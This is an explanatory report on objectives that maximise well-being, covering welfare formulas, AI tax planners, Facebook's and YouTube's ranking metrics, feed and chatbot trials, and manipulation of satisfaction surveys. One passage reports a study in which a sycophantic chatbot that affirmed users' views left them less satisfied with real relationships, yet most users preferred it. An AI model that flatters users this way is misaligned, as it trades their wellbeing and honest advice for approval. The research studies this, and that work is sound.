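With a weighted sum, the city subtracts a penalty from a plan's predicted gain for each housebound resident the plan leaves out. Plan A wins if the penalty is 0.1 points, plan B if it is 0.2 and plan C if it is 0.4. A weighted sum can rank any number of plans, but a large enough gain elsewhere always makes up for neglecting someone. Even with a penalty of 0.4, plan A would win again if its predicted gain rose to 170.

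A limit prevents this. If the city forbids any plan that leaves out more than 50 housebound residents, the system rejects plan A, whatever its gains, and chooses B. But the limit gives the system no reason to reduce the number left out from 50 to 40. And if half the staff catch flu, every plan may break the limit, so the city has to decide in advance what should happen then.

In a final check, officials can reject a plan for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a visitor whom several residents have complained about. But they can't examine all 20,800 visits a year, and after approving fifty lists in a row they may stop reading them closely. The three forms work better together. The city could use limits to rule out losses it would never accept, rank the remaining plans by a sum, and have officials check only the close or unusual cases.

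### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues use all three forms in their proposal for a "Return on Flourishing". They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, the last of which concerns the health of ecosystems. They add indicators from existing records, such as sickness absence and the use of support services, because surveys are too slow for companies adopting AI quickly. They acknowledge that these indicators can be ambiguous. For example, more visits to a counsellor may mean that staff are more distressed or that help has become easier to get.

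Total flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the flourishing of every person. In another version, F is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1. The return is the change in flourishing divided by the resources invested, C:

Return on Flourishing = ΔF ÷ C

For AI systems, they propose adding flourishing to whatever the system already maximises:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and α and β are weights. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes goods abundant, β should approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the main goal.

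A positive return is not enough for approval. An organisation should ordinarily introduce or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

1. Its total return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about cause and effect.
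5. It does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

The second and third are non-compensatory safeguards, so a gain in one dimension or group cannot make up for a serious loss in another. The company using the system should not set the thresholds and weights on its own.

Ruan and colleagues illustrate the five conditions with an imaginary company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 customer-support, analysis and administrative jobs. The rollout is staged over twelve months so that departments still waiting for the AI serve as a comparison group. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and meaning in their work. The project would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but the five conditions would require the company to redesign it, for example by guaranteeing jobs or retraining and sharing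 the gains through higher pay, and then test it again.

### The formula and its conditions

The formula for R would not protect these workers, because it leaves out the conditions. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for a similar project.

| Dimension | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 6.5 | 7.1 | +0.6 |
| Emotional | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Financial | 6.0 | 6.9 | +0.9 |
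| Relational | 6.2 | 5.0 | −1.2 |
| Spiritual | 6.0 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| Planetary | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

With equal weights, F rises by 0.05. If the company had agreed that relational well-being must not fall below 5.5, the project would fail the second condition. An AI system that maximised R would still go ahead with the project, because F rises. It could go ahead even if F fell, as long as profit rose enough.

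The weights matter just as much, and nobody has calibrated them. If relational well-being counts twice as much as each of the other dimensions, F falls by 0.13 instead of rising. The effect of α and β also depends on the units. If the company measures profit in dollars and both weights are 1, an extra $11 of profit counts for more than raising flourishing from 0 to 10, its full range. Letting β approach 1 would not make flourishing the main goal unless α shrank too.

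The formula for the return subtracts flourishing before the project from flourishing afterwards, but the first condition requires a comparison with what would have happened without the project. If rents rose sharply during the year, the formula would count the resulting stress against the AI. Dividing by cost also favours small projects. A $1,000 scheme that adds 2 points of flourishing has twice the return of a $1 million scheme that adds 1,000.

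A company with 2,000 workers would also struggle to check the third condition. If flourishing scores vary as much as life satisfaction scores, a comparison of two groups of 1,000 can reliably detect only differences of 0.25 points or more. If the company compares 100 night-shift workers who have the AI with 100 similar workers who don't, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 0.8 points, so it would probably miss a loss of half a point.

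Ruan and colleagues recognise much of this. They describe their framework as untested, say that it is not "a ready-made universal reward function", and do not want a system to maximise one number at the expense of people's rights. Yet they argue for embedding flourishing directly in AI objectives. The five conditions are much more convincing as a method of appraisal than as an objective. Developers could program the thresholds into a system as limits, but the evidence for the first condition comes from a year-long trial, and the system would have to act long before the results were available.

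### Planners in simulated economies

Some researchers have given AI systems an explicit social welfare function to maximise in simulated societies. The best-known example is a tax planner from the software company Salesforce, described in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). In the simulation, four or ten artificial agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. Each agent learned to maximise a score that rose with money, with diminishing returns, and fell with labour. The planner set the tax rate for each income bracket, shared the revenue equally among the agents, and learned which rates produced the most social welfare.

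The researchers tried two definitions of social welfare. One was an average of the agents' utility that gave more weight to those with low incomes. The other multiplied productivity, meaning the agents' total income, by equality. In a simple version of the second definition, equality is 1 minus the Gini index, similar to the inequality-adjusted income that the UN group outlined. Under this version, the planner would accept losing a tenth of all income to lower the Gini index from 0.4 to 0.3.

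In one four-agent world, the planner scored 8% higher than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on the first definition and 12% higher on the second, even though the agents learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax.

But Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that the planner's tax rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. Poorer agents could still gain overall because they received an equal share of the revenue, but few governments would propose such a tax. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up project, also does not endorse using its results in actual policymaking.

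Google DeepMind researchers based the objective of their Democratic AI on people's votes instead of writing a welfare formula. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played an online game in which they could keep their money or put it into a shared fund that grew. As Tacchetti and colleagues describe it, one player in the unequal version received 10 coins each round and the other three received fewer, in some games only 2. People played under two rules for sharing out the fund and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and the AI then searched for a rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players.

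The rule it found rewarded players for the share of their coins they contributed, so giving 1 coin out of 2 counted as much as giving 5 out of 10. Players who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. New human players preferred this rule to the ones the researchers had devised, and to the decisions of people who acted as the planner.

A rule can win votes without improving lives, however. In a game with three poorer players and one richer one, a rule can win by pleasing the three, no matter how much the fourth loses. The players also voted on how to divide money in a short game, where they could see the results. Voters have much less evidence for judging a policy that will affect their health in twenty years.

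### Work since 2025 and use by governments

Newer tax planners use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets seven tax rates for 100 simulated workers, which are also language models, and the researchers compare the results with those of Saez's formula and US federal rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's, by increasing equality without much loss of productivity. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses the earlier simulated world of wood, stone and houses, and again measures welfare as equality multiplied by productivity.

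These systems search for policies in new ways, but they still define well-being narrowly. A planner that maximises income and equality is not rewarded for reducing loneliness or illness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the social welfare function and on the simulation including all the ways people can respond. Real taxpayers can emigrate, hide income or vote the government out.

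None of this research describes a government that runs an AI system with a well-being objective. Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that its practitioners did not consider such policies ready for use. Bhutan's AI strategy names Gross National Happiness as its guiding principle but sets no targets from the country's index.

The surveys at Delft are closer to practice, although a university ran them and people made the decisions. Van der Maden and colleagues surveyed students five times and staff three times during the pandemic, and used the answers to find which questions predicted life satisfaction. After each survey, 20 to 40 students, counsellors, deans and other staff read the written answers and proposed what the university could do. Students' average life satisfaction fell from 6.4 in June 2020 to 5.3 in March 2021,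 then recovered to 6.1 by November. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the recovery was due to the project rather than the reopening of the campus. The university also learned little from the scores about what to do. Suggestions came from the written answers, including one from a student who missed chatting over coffee between classes.

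## What happened when platforms optimised for well-being or satisfaction?

Two of the largest platforms have changed what their ranking systems maximise and named their users' well-being or satisfaction as an aim. YouTube began adding satisfaction surveys to its objective around 2015, and Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. Little is publicly known about how either change affected people's lives. Better evidence comes from experiments, mostly by academics, in which hundreds or thousands of people used a different feed or chatbot, or stopped using social media.

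### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In December 2017 two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, published a post arguing that social media's effect on well-being depends on how people use it. They wrote that scrolling through other people's posts may make users feel worse, while exchanging messages and comments with people they care about can be good for them. They cited a review by Verduyn and colleagues, which linked passive use to envy and active use to a feeling of connection.

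A month later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed his product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have meaningful social interactions. Mosseri (2018), who ran the feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* how it would change. The system already counted reactions, comments and shares. It would now also predict which posts a user would want to discuss with friends, and show those higher up.

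In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) reconstructs from public statements how Facebook turned well-being into a number. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful. Engineers then built a model that predicted, from a user's past behaviour and a post's content, whether the post would lead to a meaningful interaction, and added that prediction to the ranking objective. The link to well-being was therefore indirect. It relied on earlier research about active use, which also includes furious arguments with strangers.

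Internal documents that reporters obtained in 2021 show that Facebook also wanted to quickly reverse a 2017 decline in commenting, liking and resharing, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Staff built the first version of the new score in just over a month. In an internal note, they asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in so little time. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's own data, CNN Business reports. The resulting system gave points for likes, comments and even replies to event invitations.

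Facebook had already begun to favour strong reactions in 2017, when its ranking system started giving an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", five times the value of a like (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). A baby photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post about a politician with 30 angry faces would earn 150. *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, in The Week, reports one employee's warning that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The 2018 score also valued comments, shares and emoji reactions above likes.

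The warning seems to have been right. According to documents described in press reporting that Hack Liberty reproduced, the posts with the most comments tended to be those that angered or offended people. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

*Ranking for engagement*, by the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, offers the explanation that people with extreme views engage far more than moderates do. Suppose 900 moderates and 100 partisans see two posts. If 1% of the moderates comment on the first, it gets 9 comments. If 20% of the partisans comment on the second, it gets 20 and ranks higher for everyone, although it interested only a tenth of the audience. More people then see it, and the partisans among them comment too.

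Facebook disputed parts of this account. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that the new score was not a "sea change", because the feed had long used likes, comments and shares. She said that the score drew on significant internal and external research and that the company had tested several versions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts. That is fair for the platform as a whole, but it doesn't apply to a user whose feed consists largely of political pages where anger is the usual reaction. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

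Zuckerberg accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook. He told investors that changes to video recommendations, made for the same purpose, had cut that time by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But Stray found no public figures on whether users had more interactions they considered meaningful, let alone whether they became happier. The documents show what kind of post the score rewarded, which is weaker evidence about users' lives than such figures would be. Zuckerberg had set aside the goal of relevance, but Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* now describes models that predict which content a user will find "most relevant and valuable".

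### YouTube's move from watch time to satisfaction

YouTube first used watch time as a crude measure of viewers' happiness. After the company began building its recommendation system in 2011, the engineering manager Cristos Goodrow argued that it should maximise the time people spent watching rather than the number of videos they opened. He reasoned that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute one. YouTube set itself a target of a billion hours a day. In 2016 its engineers found about 150 improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2%. Even if each had raised it by only that much, together they would have raised it by 35%.

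Stray cites research on television that contradicts Goodrow's definition. People with imperfect control over their habits watch more than they think is good for them, which lowers their well-being. Judged by watch time alone, a man who meant to go to bed at eleven but is still watching YouTube at two would count as a very satisfied user.

YouTube made some exceptions to maximising watch time. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose preview image showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent, so if YouTube had judged the policy by watch time at that point, it would have dropped it. After three months, watch time was higher than before. Goodrow attributed this to people looking for something more satisfying.

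From 2015 YouTube also asked users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and it built the answers into its objective. A 2019 paper by its engineers divides the system's goals into engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Both are measured by responses to individual videos, so a viewer can give every video five stars even if watching them all kept him up late. Partnership on AI notes that YouTube has not explained exactly what its satisfaction and "social responsibility" metrics measure, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

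### What Stray concluded from the two cases

Stray's proposed method resembles the procedure for the city's visiting list, but he would also judge managers by the chosen metric. A team that has to improve users' well-being might replace the personalised feed with a chronological list, which an algorithm adjusting its own rankings would never do.

He also wants the people affected to help choose the metric, including people who don't use the product, such as the residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with cars. He found no record that Facebook or YouTube had consulted anyone about their metrics. His example of how to do it is a much smaller project, in which researchers worked with a non-profit that sends donated food to local charities. They built a model of how each group involved would trade off a driver's travel time, poverty in the neighbourhood and the time since a charity's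 last donation. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and a voting rule picks one.

Letting each user adjust their feed would be simpler, but Stray doubts it would be enough, partly because a feed that suits each user may still be bad for their town.

### Ranking by what users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking system selected with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that the engagement-based system ranked highest, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

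The second set matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed may be what she asked for. Milli and colleagues point out a similar confusion in the debate about YouTube, where later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites.

The tweets selected for engagement expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. They made readers angrier (0.27 SD) but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, users preferred the engagement-based selection by only 0.06 SD. They liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 SD.

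The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on the other side. When two tweets had equal ratings, choosing the less hostile one avoided much of this problem. But the simulation could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and nobody used the new feed.

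A newer study of X (formerly Twitter) asked users about their values in general. Stanford University (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the main feed than posts that matched them. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by those values. They warn that the extension could echo the user's tastes.

### Six months with a different feed

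Ranking can also serve a goal for society that no individual user has chosen. Jia and colleagues call this a "societal objective function" and give the example of a feed that prioritises posts with pro-democratic attitudes. They tested the idea on a simulated platform. Researchers no longer need the company's help to test it on a real one. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can intercept posts before they reach the user's screen and reorder or remove them.

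In a study published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts they considered polarising further down participants' feeds on X for ten days. This made participants' feelings towards the other party warmer by 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that also measured well-being. The team randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. The team measured well-being with five questions from the World Health Organization, such as how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

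| What the new ranking did | Hostility between parties | Experience of the platforms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
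| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Added news from reliable and varied sources | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 |

Hostility between the parties fell slightly, and people became a little more trusting of others in general. Users' experience of the platforms got worse, mainly because of the stereotype and news feeds. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that these feeds may have pushed out posts that users valued. Users spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a company would not necessarily lose by changing its ranking.

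The effect on well-being was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.040 to +0.034 SD. That rules out a large change, at least from this amount of exposure. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Four of the five rankings aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to inform people, so the trial did not test a feed designed to improve well-being. Only about half of the participants completed a later survey, though the share was similar in every group.

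Researchers have also compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological feed and a third that gave less prominence to extreme users who post constantly. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. According to Northwestern University (2026), the third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Paying people to leave

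Deactivating social media is a stronger treatment than reordering the feed. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, while a comparison group deactivated for only the first week. Relative to that group, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook for all six weeks and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram.

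These averages were measured during a tense election campaign, so they are weak evidence about quieter times. They also come from people who left while most of their friends stayed. A teenager who quits Instagram on her own may miss invitations, which would not happen if her whole class quit together.

### Trials of chatbots

In 2025 Fang and colleagues published a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used a chatbot by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less by the end. But participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, as Ruan and colleagues point out, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than using none.

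In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

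At the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think that their standards had changed, because they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. Someone used to a chatbot that always agrees may find other people more difficult. People's general happiness or unhappiness did not differ between the three versions.

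This trial included people who used no AI, but they answered only the first and last surveys. The main results compare the chatbots with each other, so they don't show whether the neutral chatbot also made people less satisfied with their friends.

For companion chatbots, the longer-term evidence is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that those who engaged more with a social chatbot went on to spend less time with people in person, which predicted lower well-being. The indirect association between chatbot use and later well-being was −0.02, compared with 0.73 between a person's earlier and later well-being. The study did not randomly assign chatbot use, so something else, such as a break-up, could explain both the use and the lower well-being. The month-long randomised trial of relationship-seeking chatbots is stronger evidence, and it found no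 lasting benefit to users' psychological or social health.

### Small effects on very large populations

Most of these effects are too small for an individual to notice. If leaving Facebook raised life satisfaction by the same fraction of a standard deviation as it raised the emotional index, the gain would be about 0.12 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Over six weeks, that is 0.014 WELLBYs per person, worth about £180 at the British Treasury's price. If ten million people kept the gain for a year, the total would be 1.2 million WELLBYs, worth more than £15 billion. By the same conversion, the effect of the new feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could be anywhere from a loss of 0.08 points to a gain of 0.07. A trial with more than 9,000 people therefore cannot show whether a ranking would greatly benefit a country or harm it.

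Asking users what they think of the product is much easier, but their answers may be a poor substitute. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that trained its chatbot on these choices would select the version that left people less satisfied with their friends and family. In the feed trial, the news ranking worsened people's experience of the platforms but did not detectably change their well-being. Satisfaction with a product may still track satisfaction with life in some cases, but a platform would have to demonstrate the link before relying on it.

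Nobody has measured what happens when a platform changes its ranking objective for an entire population. Each feed experiment changed what some people saw and left the rest of the platform as it was. If Facebook changed everyone's feed, politicians and journalists would start writing for the new ranking, and people without an account would feel some of the effects too. Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to strengthen the reduction in hostility, but they could not test this in their trial.

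A platform could test whether the new ranking affects life satisfaction by introducing it in some cities months before others and asking a random sample of residents in all of them, including non-users, how satisfied they are with their lives. It would need more than the 25,000 people per group required to detect a difference of 0.05 points, because residents of the same city share a job market, a local government and the weather.

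## What do governments and citizens do to a well-being indicator once it is a target?

A platform or government that surveys people about their lives relies on them to answer honestly and on someone to count the answers fairly. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), the economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus argue that if a government made a national happiness index its main goal, citizens would answer strategically and politicians would manipulate the result. They conclude that the index would then stop reflecting how happy people are, even if it had done so accurately before. This is an example of the Goodhart effect in which both the people who supply the data and the people who publish it know what is at stake.

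### Why would anyone lie in a survey?

Frey and Gallus imagine a left-wing voter under a right-wing government that has promised to raise national happiness. She can punish it by rating her life a 5 when she thinks it is a 7, while a supporter of the government can help by answering 9. Both can lie without penalty, because nobody else can observe how satisfied they are. In *Happiness And Public Policies* (2012), Frey contrasts this with GDP, much of which statisticians calculate from purchases. The voter would have to change what she buys to distort GDP.

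A respondent who lies about her well-being to protest against the government has almost no effect on the average. In a survey of 10,000 people, lowering one answer by two points lowers the average by 0.0002. She would have to enjoy the protest for its own sake, as some people do when they vote in a constituency that their party never wins. If a tenth of the sample lied in the same way, the average would fall by 0.2. The government's supporters would push it back up, and Frey and Gallus accept that nobody can predict which side would have more effect.

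Politics seems to affect how people rate their lives. *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction* used answers from 6,536 Americans between 2002 and 2010 and found that Republicans' ratings were more sensitive to the political climate than Democrats'. People may really feel worse when the other party is in power, so this isn't evidence of lying.

Respondents have more reason to misreport if they act together or if the result affects them personally. Britain's National Student Survey, which asks final-year students about their courses, shows both. In 2008 a lecturer at Kingston University told students that employers would look down on their degrees if the university came bottom of the league tables. She suggested turning a four out of five into a five "because that's what everybody else is doing" (Newman, 2008, *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to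 improve job options*). The university called it an isolated incident and said staff should encourage honest answers.

Later, the government decided to use the National Student Survey in a rating scheme meant to determine which universities could raise their fees. About 25 students' unions joined a boycott, which began only after this decision. Times Higher Education's *National Student Survey 2017* (2017) reports that 12 universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, dropped out of the main results because fewer than half of their final-year students had answered. The damage was limited, since the Office for Students' *Five myths about the NSS* puts the number of institutions at 530.

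In the city with the visiting scheme, an older resident has a stronger motive than any of these students if her answer decides whether she gets a visitor.

### How could a government raise the average?

*Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) distinguishes desirable, dubious and illegitimate ways for a government to raise its happiness index. Reducing unemployment is desirable, while deleting low answers and inventing high ones is illegitimate and would be hard for outsiders to detect. Officials could defend many of the dubious methods as technical decisions.

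A government could raise measured well-being by changing the order of the survey questions. *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton, 2011) found that asking people about politics first lowered their life evaluations by far more than the worst of the crisis did, so moving the political questions to the end could raise scores substantially. A government could also run the survey on a date when scores are likely to be higher, and Frey and Gallus suggest Valentine's Day or spring.

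The choice of whom to count also affects the reported average. The table uses invented figures to show how three such choices would change the reported average when the true average is 7.0.

| Decision | Assumption | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out people in prisons and psychiatric hospitals | They are 2% of the population and average 4 | 7.06 |
| Send reminders only to prosperous districts | The prosperous half of the country averages 7.4 and the other half 6.6, and 60% of replies come from the prosperous half | 7.08 |
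| Discard very low answers as not serious | 3% of people answer 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5 | 7.20 |

The third decision would not change anyone's life, but in a country of ten million adults it would appear to produce two million WELLBYs a year, worth £26 billion at the British Treasury's price.

Finally, a government can change the definition of happiness. Bhutan had good reasons to replace its 2008 index, under which nobody counted as happy, but a government that only wanted better results could make a similar change and give the same reasons.

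### Evidence from economic statistics

Most of the evidence that governments manipulate indicators comes from economic figures. Frey and Gallus cite a report that Argentina's inflation was close to 24% when the official rate was 9.7%. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes how several countries that wanted to join the euro used accounting tricks to appear to keep their budget deficits below the required 3% of GDP. It also notes that governments have lowered unemployment rates by no longer counting the long-term unemployed.

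Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for a general pattern beyond these individual cases by comparing official GDP with satellite measurements of light at night. This light increases with economic activity and is hard for governments to fake. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's publication of the same title. Martinez estimated how much GDP growth countries reported for a given growth in light, and whether this differed between democracies and autocracies.

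Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light. The main estimate is that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, reporting 2.7% when true growth is 2%. Over 21 years, an economy that had grown 52% would appear to have grown 75%.

Light is an indirect measure, and its relationship to growth might differ in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation. Martinez found that differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap. Any other innocent explanation would also have to account for when the gap widened and which parts of GDP it appeared in. It was larger when governments had more to gain from overstating growth, and an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), lists these times as years of low growth, the run-up to elections, and the period after a country stopped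 qualifying for foreign aid. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez added that the excess growth was in public investment and government consumption, and not in trade, where other countries' records provide a check.

Democracies can overstate growth too. Research by Chan at Queensland University of Technology, also based on night lights, found that overstating growth by around 1% preceded a 0.5% rise in the share of people intending to vote for the government.

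### Satisfaction scores that staff faked

Public bodies have also manipulated satisfaction scores, usually when their staff stood to benefit. At KORAIL, South Korea's national railway, an annual customer survey affected employees' bonuses, and staff were not allowed to answer it. Moon's *"To Receive Higher Bonuses"... Korail Employees Manipulate Customer Satisfaction Scores* reports that a government audit found staff had posed as passengers in 222 of the 1,438 responses to the early 2020 survey. The Seoul regional office organised 136 of these through group chats. If real passengers gave an average of 80 out of 100 and the staff all gave 100, the published score would have been 83.

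An outside consulting firm ran the survey, but it questioned people at stations, where staff could position themselves to be questioned. Auditors suspected the same thing had happened in earlier years, but could not check because the records had been destroyed under data protection law.

Employees of South Korea's military conscription agency faked customer complaints as well as the ratings. Ryu reports in *The Secret Behind the Military Manpower Administration's High Customer Satisfaction* that they filed at least 1,000 of the 8,622 complaints the agency handled in 2017 and 2018, so that they could give its response top marks. In 2018 the agency ranked first among central government bodies, when it should have ranked below eleventh.

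British universities may have done something similar on a smaller scale. Over seven years, the body in charge of the National Student Survey investigated 30 allegations that staff had tried to influence the answers. In six of these cases, it suspected staff of filling in the survey themselves. It suppressed the results of four courses, as Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability* (2016) reports. The body pointed out that these were very few cases among hundreds of thousands of students, but it usually asked the accused university to carry out the investigation.

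### Dubai's happiness meters

Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, collects ratings of services and calls them happiness. Its "Happiness Meter" asks people to choose a smiling, neutral or sad face after they use a service. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported that 89% of two million customers were satisfied in the first year and that Dubai's ruler honoured the customs department for the best result. The city's technology agency later told CNN that the score was 90% and that it aimed for 95% by 2021.

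The meter measures whether someone was pleased with a visit to a government office, so a high score is weak evidence of their health, friendships or satisfaction with life as a whole. Satisfaction with the visit also determined only part of the 2017 ranking. Emirates 24/7 reports that 30% of the result came from interaction through digital channels, which a department could increase without improving satisfaction.

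Digital Dubai's *Happiness Meter* states that the system is not meant to make departments compete, and that departments cannot see each other's names in its comparisons. Other Emirati ratings have had serious consequences. After a 2019 study of 600 government service centres, staff at the best received two months' extra salary and the worst lost their senior managers (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces new government service centre ratings*, 2021). In Dubai's separate customer survey that year, bodies with below-average scores had two weeks to submit improvement plans (Dubai Media Incorporated's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews results of 2019 Government of Dubai Customer Happiness*), although some bodies will always be below average, however good they all are.

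Dubai's police texted residents to ask whether they were happy in Dubai, and 84% of more than 200,000 respondents said yes on the first day, The Independent reports. The police chief said that officers would phone some of the unhappy respondents. The sociologist William Davies thought this looked like an attempt to "slightly frighten people" into replying, according to the Irish Examiner's *QUIRKY WORLD ... Unhappy people in Dubai can expect cops to call*. A foreign worker whose visa depends on her job might well say yes even if she were unhappy. None of this shows that officials in Dubai falsified a score, but staff and residents faced the pressures that Frey and Gallus describe.

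### How well do the usual defences work?

There is little direct evidence that governments manipulate national well-being surveys. Frey and Gallus do not name any happiness index that a government has falsified, and they acknowledge that there is little research even on how far governments manipulate economic data. Their argument also assumes that voters judge a government mainly by the index, which is not true of any country discussed so far. The Arab ministers who dismissed Gallup's life ratings, for example, had no reason to tamper with them. The lack of scandals may therefore mean only that little has depended on these surveys.

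One defence is to have an independent statistical office run the survey. Frey thinks this helps less than people hope, because even central banks that are independent by law tend to give in to governments. Academics could expose manipulation, but may keep quiet if they depend on public research money. Independence still makes crude methods, such as dropping low answers, riskier, because a minister would have to persuade statisticians to go along and one of them might tell a journalist.

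Frey prefers competition, in which trade unions, charities and others publish their own indices. Competition also answers one of the strongest objections to subjective measures, Frey and Gallus's argument that survey answers are easier to falsify than GDP because no observable truth lies behind them. They are right about a single answer, but another organisation can put the same question to a new random sample and compare the averages. Two surveys of about 1,600 people each would probably be enough to detect that one average is 0.2 points too high. Gallup, for example, recorded the fall in Egyptians' life ratings without relying on the Egyptian government.

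The two surveys would have to match closely because the order of questions matters so much. Gallup found a partial solution in 2009. It asked half of its respondents a political question, then a question about their personal lives, before asking them to evaluate their lives. The personal question removed most of the political question's effect, and Gallup could measure what remained by comparing the two halves of the sample.

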